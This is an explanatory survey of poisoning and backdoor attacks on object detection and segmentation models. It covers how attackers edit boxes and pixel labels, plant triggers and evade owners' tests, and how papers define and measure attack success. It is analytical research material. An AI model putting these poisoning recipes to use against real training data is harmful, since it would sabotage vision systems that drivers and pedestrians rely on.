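# Targeted poisoning of object detection and instance segmentation: attacks through bounding boxes and pixel labels

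## What detection and segmentation models learn from, and what poisoning is

Object detection models find the objects in an image and name the class of each one. Segmentation models assign each pixel to an object or class. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and robots rely on these models. The models learn from photographs that people have annotated, either with a rectangle and a class for each object or with a class for each pixel. Data poisoning means corrupting this training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose.

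An image classifier assigns one class to a whole picture, so an attacker has one label per training image to corrupt. Detectors and segmentation models learn from much more detailed labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the attack surface of both "richer" because an attacker may want to hide an object, misplace it, or change one object without affecting the rest of the output.

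### Four tasks and their annotations

In a street photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high, a car is centred at (320, 240), measured from the top left corner. The car is 120 pixels wide and 90 high, and 7,000 pixels show some part of it. A pedestrian stands a short distance away. Four kinds of model would treat this picture differently.

| Task | What the model outputs | What the annotation contains |
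|---|---|---|
| Image classification | One class for the whole image | One label, such as "street" |
| Object detection | A class, a box and a confidence score for each object | Two boxes, one with the class "car" and one with "pedestrian" |
| Semantic segmentation | A class for every pixel | A label map of 307,200 entries, 7,000 of them "car" |
| Instance segmentation | A class, a box and a mask for each object | Two masks with their classes, usually with boxes too |

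The car's bounding box covers 120 × 90 = 10,800 pixels and its mask only 7,000, so about a third of the box is road or other surroundings. A label map is as precise as a mask but doesn't separate objects of the same class, so a second car parked right against the first would merge with it into one region. Instance segmentation keeps the two cars apart, which is why *Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) describes it as both semantic and a form of detection.

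A box takes four numbers, and there are competing conventions about which four. The centre format gives the centre, the width and the height, so the car is (320, 240, 120, 90). The corner format gives the top left and bottom right corners. To convert, subtract half the width and half the height from the centre, then add them:

$$x_1 = 320 - 60 = 260,\quad y_1 = 240 - 45 = 195,\quad x_2 = 320 + 60 = 380,\quad y_2 = 240 + 45 = 285$$

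That makes the car (260, 195, 380, 285). In the other direction, the differences between the corners' coordinates give the width and height, and their midpoint gives the centre. The *box_convert* function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, also handles a format that gives one corner and the size, here (260, 195, 120, 90). Some detectors divide all the values by the image's dimensions, which turns the car's centre and size into (0.5, 0.5, 0.1875, 0.1875).

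All of this is stored as text. AWS's *The COCO dataset format*, a help page for Amazon's cloud customers, shows a sample file in which each object has a class number, a box in the mixed format, an outline and an area. Class 0 is one model of smart speaker and class 1 is another, so changing a single digit would relabel one as the other.

Producing such files is slow. COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that many attack papers use, contains 2.5 million annotated objects in 328,000 images. According to *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014), eight crowd workers per image marked which kinds of object were present, and eight workers then located each one. A single worker drew each outline, which took over 22 working hours per thousand outlines, and three to five others judged whether it fitted. In total, the annotation took more than 70,000 hours. For their detection experiments,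 Lin and colleagues computed the boxes from the outlines, so an error in an outline can carry over into a box. Few organisations have the resources to repeat this work, which creates most of the opportunities for poisoning.

### How a detector learns from boxes

Training starts with a bookkeeping problem. The model puts out far more candidate boxes than there are objects, and some rule has to decide which candidates answer for the car, which for the pedestrian and which for nothing at all. The usual yardstick is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

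$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. Shifting a copy of the car's box 30 pixels to the right leaves an overlap of 90 × 90 = 8,100 pixels out of the 13,500 that the two boxes cover together, an IoU of 0.6. A 40-pixel shift gives an IoU of exactly 0.5.

Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, cover the image with reference boxes called anchors, nine at each position in three sizes and three shapes, which comes to some 21,600 for a typical image. An anchor counts as "object" if its IoU with an annotated box exceeds 0.7, or if no other anchor overlaps that box better. It counts as background if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3. Anchors that fall in between play no part in training. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, then has two terms:

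$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a} \ell_{\text{class}}(p_a, y_a) + \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{a} y_a\,\ell_{\text{box}}(t_a, u_a)$$

Here $p_a$ is the predicted probability that anchor $a$ holds an object, and $y_a$ is the label from the annotations, 1 or 0. The vectors $t_a$ and $u_a$ describe the predicted and annotated boxes relative to the anchor, $N$ and $M$ are normalising constants, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Suppose an anchor 128 wide and 96 high has its centre at (328, 240). Its IoU with the car is about 0.83, so it counts as "object". Its horizontal target is (320 − 328)/128, or about −0.06, and its width target is log(120/128), also about −0.06. The model should therefore learn to move this box slightly left and shrink it a little.

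The factor $y_a$ switches the box term off for background. Annotators don't draw the background; it is whatever no annotated box covers. If an annotator leaves out the car, training loses one example of a car, and the anchors lying on the car become background examples, which teaches the model to classify the car as background.

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector. The first stage uses the anchors to propose regions that may hold an object, and the second gives each proposal a class and a tighter box. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes directly.

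A newer family of detectors builds on the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which uses no anchors and always makes a fixed number of predictions, many more than an image has objects. Training pads the list of annotated objects with "no object" entries to match the number of predictions, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the best overall match, judged by class probability and box fit. With 100 predictions, the street photograph would supply two real targets and 98 "no object" ones. Every pair contributes a classification loss, but only the two real ones contribute a box loss. Carion and colleagues cut the weight of the "no object" entries by a factor of ten to keep them from dominating the classification loss.

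For an attacker, the similarities between these designs matter more than their differences. All of them treat the annotated boxes as correct and learn from unannotated areas as examples of background.

### From raw boxes to a score

A trained detector gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the user discards boxes that score below a threshold, often 0.5. With that threshold, an attacker can make a car disappear from the results by lowering its confidence from 0.9 to 0.4, even if the model still predicts a box around it.

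Most detectors also report the same object several times. Suppose three boxes land on the car with confidences of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box at 0.92, removes any other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and then repeats with the most confident box still left. DETR doesn't need this step because its one-to-one pairing penalizes duplicates during training.

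The standard score is mean average precision (mAP). A reported box counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with an annotated object reaches a threshold. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), which set out four kinds of backdoor attack on detectors, uses an IoU threshold of 0.5. COCO's main score averages over several IoU thresholds.

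Two kinds of damage can have little effect on mAP. At a threshold of 0.5, the car's box can shift 40 pixels sideways, a third of the car's width, and still count as correct. Failure on a single class also has little effect, because mAP averages over classes. COCO's 2014 release has 80 classes, so if one with an average precision of 58 per cent fell to zero, mAP would lose only about 0.7 points.

### How segmentation models learn from pixels

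Semantic segmentation needs no matching, because the label map gives a class for every pixel. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, trained a network end to end on this task. The network predicts a class for each pixel, a classification loss compares it with the annotated class, and the training loss is the sum of these losses over the image. The sum excludes pixels that the annotators marked as ambiguous. Each of the car's 7,000 pixels is thus a separate training example, and an attacker can change the labels of 70 of them or all of them.

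The obvious score, the share of pixels with the right class, is a poor one. *Efficient Yet Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2017) advises against it because background pixels are in the majority. On the street photograph, a model that got everything right except the car, which it called background, would still score 97.7 per cent. Mean IoU is stricter. With $N_{ij}$ for the number of pixels of class $i$ that the model assigns to class $j$, the IoU of class $i$ is

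$$\text{IoU}_i = \frac{N_{ii}}{\sum_j N_{ij} + \sum_j N_{ji} - N_{ii}}$$

and the score is the average over all classes, background included. The model that missed the car now gets zero for that class, and its mean over background, car and pedestrian drops to about 66 per cent.

Mean IoU is also fairly insensitive to errors at the edges of objects. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2016), a later version of Long and colleagues' work, reports that correct label maps still scored 92.8 per cent after being shrunk by a factor of 16 and enlarged again, which blurred them. A model can therefore label a thin object badly or misplace an outline without changing the score much.

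Instance segmentation combines both kinds of learning. Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN with a branch that predicts a mask inside each proposed region, so its loss is the sum of a class term, a box term and a mask term. The mask term applies only to regions whose IoU with an annotated box is at least 0.5. At inference, the model predicts boxes, filters them with NMS, and then predicts masks for the 100 highest-scoring boxes, so an object without a box gets no mask.

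### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse in general. Targeted poisoning makes it fail on particular, unaltered test inputs. Backdoor poisoning trains it to follow a hidden rule that applies only when a certain pattern, the trigger, is in the image. Many authors use "targeted" more loosely, for any attack that aims at a specific wrong output. Most work on detectors concerns backdoors, because a model that fails only when the trigger appears will pass its owner's tests.

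The idea goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits, where one bright pixel in a corner was enough to make a network classify a digit as another of their choosing. They then attacked a traffic sign detector, a Faster R-CNN trained on 8,612 American road images with annotated boxes. In copies of the training images, they pasted a small picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower onto signs, using the annotated boxes to place it and scale it to about the size of a Post-it note. Wherever the picture appeared on a stop sign, they changed the sign's class to "speed limit".

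The three resulting models classified 90 to 94 per cent of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 per cent, against 90.0 for an unpoisoned model. But accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 per cent to as little as 76.3, which a user who checked each class separately might have noticed. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This single photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often.

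Later papers have kept the recipe. In the notation of Chan and colleagues, the attacker blends a trigger into an image $x$,

$$x_{\text{poisoned}} = \alpha \otimes x_{\text{trigger}} + (1 - \alpha) \otimes x,$$

where $\alpha$ sets, pixel by pixel, how strongly the trigger shows, and then edits the boxes or classes to match the goal. *BadDet* defines the poisoning rate as the number of altered images divided by the number of images in the dataset. At 5 per cent, an attacker of COCO's 118,000 training images would have to alter 5,900. The figure depends a good deal on what one counts. COCO images have about seven annotated objects each, so an attacker who touched one object in each of those images would have poisoned 5 per cent of the images but only some 0.7 per cent of the objects.

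The victim then trains the model as usual. Minimising the standard classification and box losses over clean and poisoned data together produces the backdoor, as *DETOUR* (2026) explains, so the attacker does not have to touch the training code. Recent work mostly groups the outcomes as *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) does, into objects that change class, objects that disappear and detections of objects that aren't there. *BadDet+* (2026) notes that there are only a few attacks on detectors, and even fewer effective countermeasures, compared with a large literature on image classifiers.

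Poisoning differs from the better-known adversarial example, in which the attacker leaves training alone and computes a small change to the input that fools an honestly trained model. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists similar outcomes for these attacks: vanishing objects, fabricated objects and wrong classes. But an adversarial attacker has to find a weakness the model already has, whereas a poisoner creates one and can choose a trigger as ordinary as a yellow sticker. A backdoor also requires access to the input, since somebody has to show the trigger to the camera, but poisoning without a trigger does not.

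### Who could alter the data

Chan and colleagues consider an attacker who publishes a dataset online in which a small part of the images and annotations is corrupt, and who has no influence on what the user does with it. Anyone who downloads training data is exposed to this attack, as is anyone who collects images from sources that strangers can write to.

A hired annotator controls less of the data, usually the boxes and masks but not the photographs, and so can attack only by altering annotations. How much damage the annotator can do depends on how the annotations are checked. In COCO, three workers checked every outline. If one objected, two more voted, and the outline needed four approvals out of five. Lin and colleagues designed this process to catch careless work, but it would also hinder a saboteur. A project that pays for only a single pass over each image lacks this protection.

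The supplier of a pretrained model can attack without access to the user's data. Many developers download a network that someone else has trained and adapt it to their own task, which is called fine-tuning. To test whether a backdoor survives this, Gu and colleagues took a poisoned model for American signs, which misclassified signs at random when the trigger was present, and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The trigger then cut accuracy from 74.9 to 61.6 per cent, compared with a drop of only 2.5 points in a model that had never been poisoned. The backdoor had partly survived, but it was much weaker than in the original model, which had misclassified nearly every sign with the trigger. A company paid to do the whole training has the most freedom, since it can alter the data, the training settings and the finished weights.

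Poisoning has happened outside the laboratory, but the cases that Cinà and colleagues cite involve chatbots and search engines. In one, a group of extremists uploaded mislabelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search. The evidence for detectors and segmentation models comes from researchers who poisoned their own models.

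## How the attacker's goal is written down for one label, a set of boxes and a set of pixels

For an attack on an image classifier, let $x$ be a training image, $y$ its label and $t$ the class that the attacker wants. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the images and replaces $y$ with $t$, so the street photograph's label might change from "street" to "car park". At test time, the attack succeeds on an image if the model outputs $t$. Because a classifier outputs only one class, a successful attack also removes the true class from the output.

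A detector returns a list of boxes, and a segmentation model returns 307,200 labels for this photograph. The attacker therefore has to specify which boxes or labels should change, and a researcher measuring the attack has to decide which changes count as success. Papers define success differently, so the same output can count as a success in one paper and a failure in another.

### From one label to a list and a grid

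Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, write the annotation of an object as

$$a = [\hat{x}, \hat{y}, w, h, c],$$

which is the centre format with the class added. The car is [320, 240, 120, 90, car]. They set aside a part $D_s$ of the dataset for poisoning and apply two functions to it. The poisoned-image generator $G_x$ adds the trigger, and the poisoned-annotation generator $G_a$ edits the annotation:

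$$D_m = \{(G_x(x),\, G_a(a)) : (x, a) \in D_s\}$$

The victim then trains on $D_m$ together with the untouched remainder.

$G_a$ fully specifies the attacker's goal. To turn the car into a bus, $G_a$ returns [320, 240, 120, 90, bus]. To move it 60 pixels to the right, $G_a$ returns [380, 240, 120, 90, car]. Luo and colleagues wanted objects to vanish, so their $G_a$ sets the width and height to zero and returns [320, 240, 0, 0, car]. A function that turns one annotation into another can't add a pedestrian annotation to an image of an empty road. To do that, $G_a$ has to take the image's whole list of objects and return a list that may be longer or shorter.

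*DETOUR* uses a function of this kind, $\eta$, which acts on all the annotations of an image at once. With $T$ for the function that adds the trigger and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the training objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{clean}}} L(f_\theta(x), y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{poison}}} L(f_\theta(T(x)), \eta(y)).$$

Both sums use the same loss $L$, so together they are equivalent to the single sum over the whole dataset that Luo and colleagues write. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, the clean sum has 19 times as many terms as the poisoned one. The poisoned sum can still shape the model's behaviour because clean images don't contain the trigger, so their terms don't directly contradict the poisoned ones.

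For segmentation, the annotation is a label map, with $y(i,j)$ for the class of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. The attacker chooses a set of pixels $S$ and changes only those:

$$y'(i,j) = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } (i,j) \in S \\ y(i,j) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If $S$ is the car and $t$ is "road", 7,000 of the 307,200 labels change, or about 2.3 per cent. If 5 per cent of the images were poisoned and each resembled this one, the attacker would change about one pixel label in 880 across the dataset. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) train on the same kind of two-part sum, with label maps in place of boxes.

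| Task | Clean annotation | Poisoned annotation | On the street photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | $y$ | $t$ | "street" becomes "car park" |
| Detection | A list of entries $[\hat{x}, \hat{y}, w, h, c]$ | The list with entries edited, removed or added | "car" becomes "bus", or the car's entry goes |
| Semantic segmentation | $y(i,j)$ for every pixel | $t$ inside $S$, $y(i,j)$ outside | 7,000 labels change from "car" to "road" |

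An attacker can erase the car from a list of boxes by deleting its box. A label map has a fixed number of entries, and a segmentation model gives each pixel exactly one class, the one with the highest probability, so to erase the car there the attacker must choose another class for its pixels. This difference affects every later definition.

### Success as a condition on a set of boxes

Let $P$ be the set of boxes that the detector reports for an image with the trigger, after the confidence threshold and NMS. Let $b$ be the annotated box of the object under attack and $v$ its true class, the victim class. It helps to have a short name for "the detector found something of class $k$ here":

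$$\text{found}(k, b) \iff P \text{ contains a box of class } k \text{ whose IoU with } b \text{ is at least } \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ is usually 0.5. Each of the four goals is then a condition on what $P$ must and must not contain.

| Goal | Condition | On the street photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | found($t$, $b$) and not found($v$, $b$) | A "bus" box on the car, and no "car" box there |
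| Disappearance | not found($v$, $b$) | No "car" box on the car |
| Generation | found($t$, $g$), where $g$ is a place without an object | A "pedestrian" box on empty road |
| Mislocalisation | found($v$, $b + d$) and not found($v$, $b$) | A "car" box 60 pixels too far right, and none on the car |

These conditions adapt those in *Phantom*, a 2026 paper on backdoors that activate when two objects overlap. Its general template requires that the detector works normally on clean images, that the victim's original box is absent when the trigger is present, and that a box of the target class appears at a position computed from the victim's box and the trigger's. *Phantom* states these conditions as exact membership, so a pair of box and class either is in $P$ or isn't. A real detector almost never reproduces an annotated box to the pixel, so applying the definitions in practice requires an overlap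 threshold, which causes some of the problems described below.

**Misclassification.** Suppose the detector reports both the target class, "bus", with a confidence of 0.93 and the true class, "car", with 0.71 on the same car. Software that brakes for cars would still receive a "car" detection. This happens easily because many detectors apply NMS to each class separately, so a "bus" box doesn't remove a "car" box. Most researchers have nevertheless counted this as a successful attack. In the notation above, they checked only found($t$, $b$) and left out the second half of the condition.

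*BadDet+* uses two rates to separate these cases. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked objects on which the detector finds the target class, and the true detection rate (TDR) is the share on which it still finds the original class. The share of objects on which the attack replaced the original class with the target class is at least ASR minus TDR and at most 100 per cent minus TDR. For the original *BadDet* attack on FCOS, a one-stage detector, the ASR on COCO was 99.45 per cent and the TDR was 75.94 per cent. So the attack replaced the original class on roughly 24 per cent of objects, and on nearly all the others it only added a second box.

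The definitions differ most for disappearance. Suppose the trigger makes the detector report a car as a bus. *BadDet+* defines an object as having disappeared if the detector no longer finds its original class, so the attack succeeds. *DETOUR* requires that no reported box of any class overlap the object by $\tau$ or more, so the bus box makes the attack fail. Now suppose the detector still reports "car" but puts the box 60 pixels too far right. The IoU with the true position falls to one third, and the car counts as gone under both definitions, even though a "car" box still partly covers it.

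Chan and colleagues also count an object as vanished when the detector's confidence in it drops from above 0.5 to below 0.5. To rule out that the trigger was hiding objects just by covering them, they ran the same test on unpoisoned detectors, and fewer than 5 per cent of objects vanished.

The formula printed in *DETOUR* has another gap. It counts an image as a success if none of the image's objects of the chosen class has a matching box, so an image with no such object always counts. If the attacker wants buses to disappear, the street photograph, which contains no bus, is a success before any detector is trained. The formula therefore gives a sensible figure only if every test image contains the chosen class. It also doesn't check the rest of the output, so a detector that found nothing at all would score as well as one that missed only the car, even though the stated goal is to leave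 other predictions intact.

The *BadDet+* paper treats disappearance as a special case of misclassification, with the background as the target class. Many detectors have an explicit background class, and the others in effect treat a box as background when its scores are low for every class. With either kind of detector, the attacker has to suppress confident predictions of the true class and steer the detector towards a new class or no detection.

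**Generation.** Chan and colleagues centre the invented object's box on the trigger. For example, if the trigger is 20 pixels square and sits on empty road with its top left corner at (500, 200), its centre is (510, 210). To invent a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 high, the attacker adds an annotation with the class "pedestrian" and the box (490, 160, 530, 260), in corner format, to the list. The attacker leaves the two genuine entries unchanged.

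Chan and colleagues count a success only when a box of the target class appears on the trigger with sufficient confidence and overlap. *DETOUR* counts a success when at least one box of the target class, anywhere in the image, overlaps every real object by less than $\tau$. Ordinary false alarms also meet this condition, as does a badly placed box around a real pedestrian. Such a score therefore means little without the score of an unpoisoned detector on the same images.

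**Mislocalisation.** In *Phantom*, the attacker shifts the box by a fixed offset and keeps the class. With an overlap threshold, the shift has to be large enough for the old position to count as empty. If a box of width $w$ moves sideways by $d$, its IoU with the original is $(w-d)/(w+d)$, so the original position counts as empty only if

$$d > w\,\frac{1-\tau}{1+\tau}.$$

For the car, the attacker must shift the box by 40 pixels to succeed at a threshold of 0.5, but by only about 17 at 0.75. A 30-pixel shift would count as a failed attack at 0.5, although it might well matter to a driver.

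Two papers can report very different attack success rates (ASR) for equally strong attacks if one counts images and the other counts objects. The *DETOUR* formula for misclassification counts an image as a success if any real object in it gets a box of the target class. *BadDet+* counts objects, and tests each one in its own copy of the image, where only that object has the trigger. If 100 images contain seven objects each and the trigger changes one object per image, the ASR is 100 per cent when counted by image and about 14 per cent when counted by object.

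### Six goals, and how far a trigger reaches

*DETOUR* has the most complete list of goals for boxes. It defines targeted and untargeted versions of misclassification, disappearance and generation by how $\eta$ changes the annotations. It has no goal for moving a box.

| | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | Every box gets class $t$. The car and the pedestrian both become buses. | Every class number $c$ becomes $(c + 1) \bmod \kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the number of classes. In COCO's usual order, the pedestrian becomes a bicycle and the car a motorcycle. |
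| Disappearance | Boxes of one chosen class go. The car goes and the pedestrian stays. | All boxes go. |
| Generation | New boxes of class $t$ appear where there is no object. | New boxes with arbitrary classes appear where there is no object. |

"Untargeted" is an odd name for the cyclic shift, since the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class each object gets. The success condition is looser than the annotation because it accepts any wrong class on a real object. An unpoisoned detector that confuses a van with a lorry would also meet it. The paper also describes targeted misclassification inconsistently. Its summary of the goals limits the attack to objects of one specified category, so only the car would become a bus, but its formula relabels every box in the image.

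Luo and colleagues and *BadDet+* use "untargeted disappearance" in a second sense, to mean that any object with the trigger on it vanishes, whatever its class. If the trigger is on the car, only the car vanishes, whereas in *DETOUR* the pedestrian vanishes too.

Chan and colleagues treat the number of objects a trigger affects separately from the choice of target class. In their regional misclassification attack, each trigger is meant to change only the object it sits on, so the attacker puts one in the top left corner of every box that doesn't already have the target class. In their global attack, a single trigger in the corner of the image is meant to change every object in it. The poisoned annotations are the same for both attacks, which differ only in where the triggers are. In each, the car and the pedestrian keep their coordinates and are relabeled as buses.

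This leaves the regional attack with an ambiguity that the authors don't discuss. Every object that changes class in a poisoned image has its own trigger, and the clean images have no triggers. The training data therefore never show an object with a trigger beside an ordinary one that keeps its class, and a model could fit them equally well by learning that any trigger changes labels across the whole image. The *BadDet+* experiments include this comparison, because each poisoned image has exactly one object with a trigger and its neighbours keep their class.

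### Choosing the set of pixels

With a label map, the attacker makes all these choices by choosing $S$. For example, the street photograph might contain a second car, a blue one farther away that covers 3,000 pixels, in addition to the first, which is red and covers 7,000. If $S$ is the whole image, the attacker overwrites all 307,200 labels. If $S$ is every pixel labelled "car", 10,000 labels change, or 3.3 per cent. If $S$ is only the red car, 7,000 labels change, as before. $S$ can also be a patch of road, which the attacker labels "car" to add an object that isn't in the photograph.

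Zhang and colleagues sort these possibilities by what the pixels are and what they become. They use the common distinction between object classes, which are countable things with clear outlines (such as cars and people), and "stuff" classes, which are regions without a definite shape (such as road, sky and vegetation). They call stuff "background" in their attack names.

| Victim class | Target class: object | Target class: background |
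|---|---|---|
| Object | Object-to-object: a pedestrian becomes a car | Object-to-background: a car becomes road |
| Background | Background-to-object: empty road becomes a car | Background-to-background: pavement becomes road |

For a detector, "background" means the area outside the boxes, but in a label map the road is a class like any other and has its own labels, which an attacker can change.

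Three of the four categories resemble goals for boxes. Object-to-object corresponds to misclassification, object-to-background to disappearance and background-to-object to generation. Background-to-background has no equivalent, because a detector that looks for cars and pedestrians does not mark the pavement. For a self-driving car it may be the most worrying of the four, because if the pavement becomes road, the drivable area would include a place where people walk. It can also involve changing far more labels than the others. If the pavement covered 40,000 pixels, the attacker would be changing 13 per cent of the labels in the photograph.

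Mislocalisation amounts to a small object-to-background attack combined with a small background-to-object attack, so it doesn't get its own category. To shift the car's region to the right, an attacker would relabel a strip on its left edge from "car" to "road" and a strip beyond its right edge from "road" to "car".

The grid doesn't specify when the attack should happen or which objects it should affect, so Zhang and colleagues add two finer categories, which an attacker can combine with the grid. In an instance-level attack, only the object with the trigger changes. If the trigger is on the red car, its 7,000 pixels become road and the blue car's 3,000 don't change. This works only when the victim is an object, since road and sky don't come in separate instances. The attacker also needs to know where one car stops and the next begins, which a label map doesn't record if the two regions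 touch.

A conditional attack requires a circumstance as well as a trigger. In the paper's example, a car becomes drivable ground only if it is red and has the trigger. Written as a rule for $S$:

$$S = \begin{cases} \text{the pixels of the car} & \text{if it has the trigger and is red} \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A blue car with the trigger keeps its labels, and so does a red car without it. An attacker can add such a condition to any of the four combinations in the grid. The training data would presumably have to include some blue cars with the trigger and correct labels, because a model trained with the trigger only on red cars could fit its data without using the colour. A tester who found the trigger but tried it only on a blue car would see nothing wrong.

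### Measuring success in pixels

Zhang and colleagues use three figures. The attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N_{\text{victim}}},$$

where $N_{\text{victim}}$ is the number of pixels under attack and $N_{\text{success}}$ is the number of those that the model assigns to the target class. The pixels in the denominator depend on the goal. For an instance-level attack they are the pixels of the chosen instance, and for a background-to-object attack they are the region where the invented object should appear. In all other cases they are all the pixels of the victim class.

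The other two figures show whether the model still works. Clean benign accuracy (CBA) is the mean IoU on ordinary test images. Poisoned benign accuracy (PBA) is the mean IoU on images with the trigger, leaving out the pixels under attack. If the trigger made the model label the car as road but also label parts of the pavement as sky, PBA would fall and ASR would not.

Nothing like TDR is necessary for pixels, because each pixel has only one class, so one that has become "road" can't still be "car". Stray detections elsewhere in the image don't inflate the ASR either, because the pixels under attack are fixed in advance.

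But counting pixels also has problems. Suppose the attacker wants the red car to become road, and the model labels 6,300 of the car's 7,000 pixels "road", 200 "pavement" and 500 "car". The ASR is 90 per cent. If the attacker only cares about hiding the car, the 200 pavement pixels are successes too, and the figure should be nearly 93 per cent. The ASR also doesn't depend on where the 500 "car" pixels are. They would probably matter little if scattered along the car's outline, but if they form a solid patch that a driving system would still treat as an obstacle, the attack has failed.

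Large objects also dominate the pixel-level ASR. With both cars under attack, a model that completely erased only the red car would have an ASR of 70 per cent, while one that completely erased only the blue car would have an ASR of 30 per cent. Counting objects, as *BadDet+* does for boxes, would give 50 per cent in both cases. In street scenes, nearby vehicles cover many times the area of distant ones, so a high pixel-level ASR mostly reflects the attack's success on nearby vehicles.

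### What "targeted" means

The word "targeted" has already come up in several senses, some of which conflict. Cinà and colleagues separate them by describing an attack in two ways. Attack specificity is whether the attacker wants errors on particular samples or on any sample. Error specificity is whether the attacker wants one particular wrong class or any wrong class.

In much of the work on detectors, "targeted" means that the attacker chooses the output class. For example, the attacker may want every object with the trigger to be detected as a bus, whatever its true class. A disappearance attack has no output class to choose, so "targeted" refers to the victims instead, as when an attack makes cars vanish but not pedestrians. Chan and colleagues use "target class" for the class that vanishes in their disappearance attack and for the class that appears in their other three attacks. It is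 clearer to call the true class of the attacked object the victim class and the class the attacker wants to see instead the target class, as *Phantom* does. A disappearance attack then has a victim class, unless it applies to every object, and has no target class, unless the background is counted as one.

The third sense is the narrowest, and it is the one that Cinà and colleagues use for targeted poisoning: no trigger, and errors only on inputs chosen in advance. As *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes these attacks, the target is a single image. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, write the goal as a problem with two levels:

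$$\min_{D_p} \; \ell\big((x_*, t);\, \theta'\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta' = \arg\min_\theta \; \ell(D_{\text{train}};\, \theta)$$

The inner level is ordinary training on a dataset $D_{\text{train}}$ that includes the poisoned images $D_p$. At the outer level, the attacker selects $D_p$ so that the trained model assigns the chosen image $x_*$ to class $t$. The attacker does not modify $x_*$. The problem is hard to solve directly because every change to the poisoned images changes the outcome of training.

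Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found a shortcut. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a particular photograph of a fish, $x_*$, as a dog. The attacker starts from a photograph of a dog, $x_0$, and looks for an image $p$ that resembles the dog to a person and the fish to the network:

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|\phi(x) - \phi(x_*)\|^2 + \beta \|x - x_0\|^2$$

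Here $\phi(x)$ is the network's internal description of an image just before the final layer, and $\beta$ sets how closely $p$ must resemble the dog. An honest annotator labels $p$ "dog". When the victim retrains the final layer, the boundary between the classes has to shift to put $p$ on the dog side. The fish has almost the same internal description as $p$, so it tends to end up on that side too.

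One poisoned image was enough in all 1,099 trials, each with a different photograph as the target, and overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The set-up favoured the attacker, though, because the network had more trainable weights than training images and so, as the authors point out, was bound to fit the poisoned image exactly. When the victim retrained every layer, the attack needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded up to 60 per cent of the time.

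An average success rate can also hide large differences between attacks. Xu and colleagues ran 900 such attacks on pictures of aeroplanes, eight times each, with poisoned images making up 1 per cent of the training data. The mean success rate was 79 per cent, but 59 per cent of the attacks worked in all eight runs and 17 per cent worked in less than 40 per cent of them. The outcome depended heavily on which picture and which wrong class the attacker chose.

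A single known photograph is also an unrealistic target for an object that moves. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, instead targeted a physical object, such as one particular sports car, and measured success over many photographs of it. An earlier attack worked mainly when the test photograph showed the car from an angle close to the one the attacker had used. Their own attack had a success rate of about 55 per cent on objects under varying backgrounds and lighting, compared with zero without poisoning.

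All of these experiments attacked image classifiers. The equivalent goal for a detector is that whenever one particular car is in the picture, with no trigger anywhere, found(car, $b$) should be false for that car and remain true for all others. A search found no published demonstration of this, which is weak evidence that nobody has managed it. The attack is probably harder against a detector, because a classifier makes one prediction per image, but a detector may cover the same car with dozens of overlapping candidate boxes, and the attacker would have to suppress all of them. *AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on poisoning in military applications, makes the general point that attacks on classifiers probably don't carry over one-to-one, because a detector has to find objects as well as classify them.

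The same paper gives a reason to concentrate on triggers: if a detector failed on an entire class with no trigger present, extensive testing would reveal it. That is plausible, at least if the testers look at each class separately. But testing would reveal a failure confined to one car only if the test set included a photograph of that car.

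## Relabelling, deleting and inventing boxes

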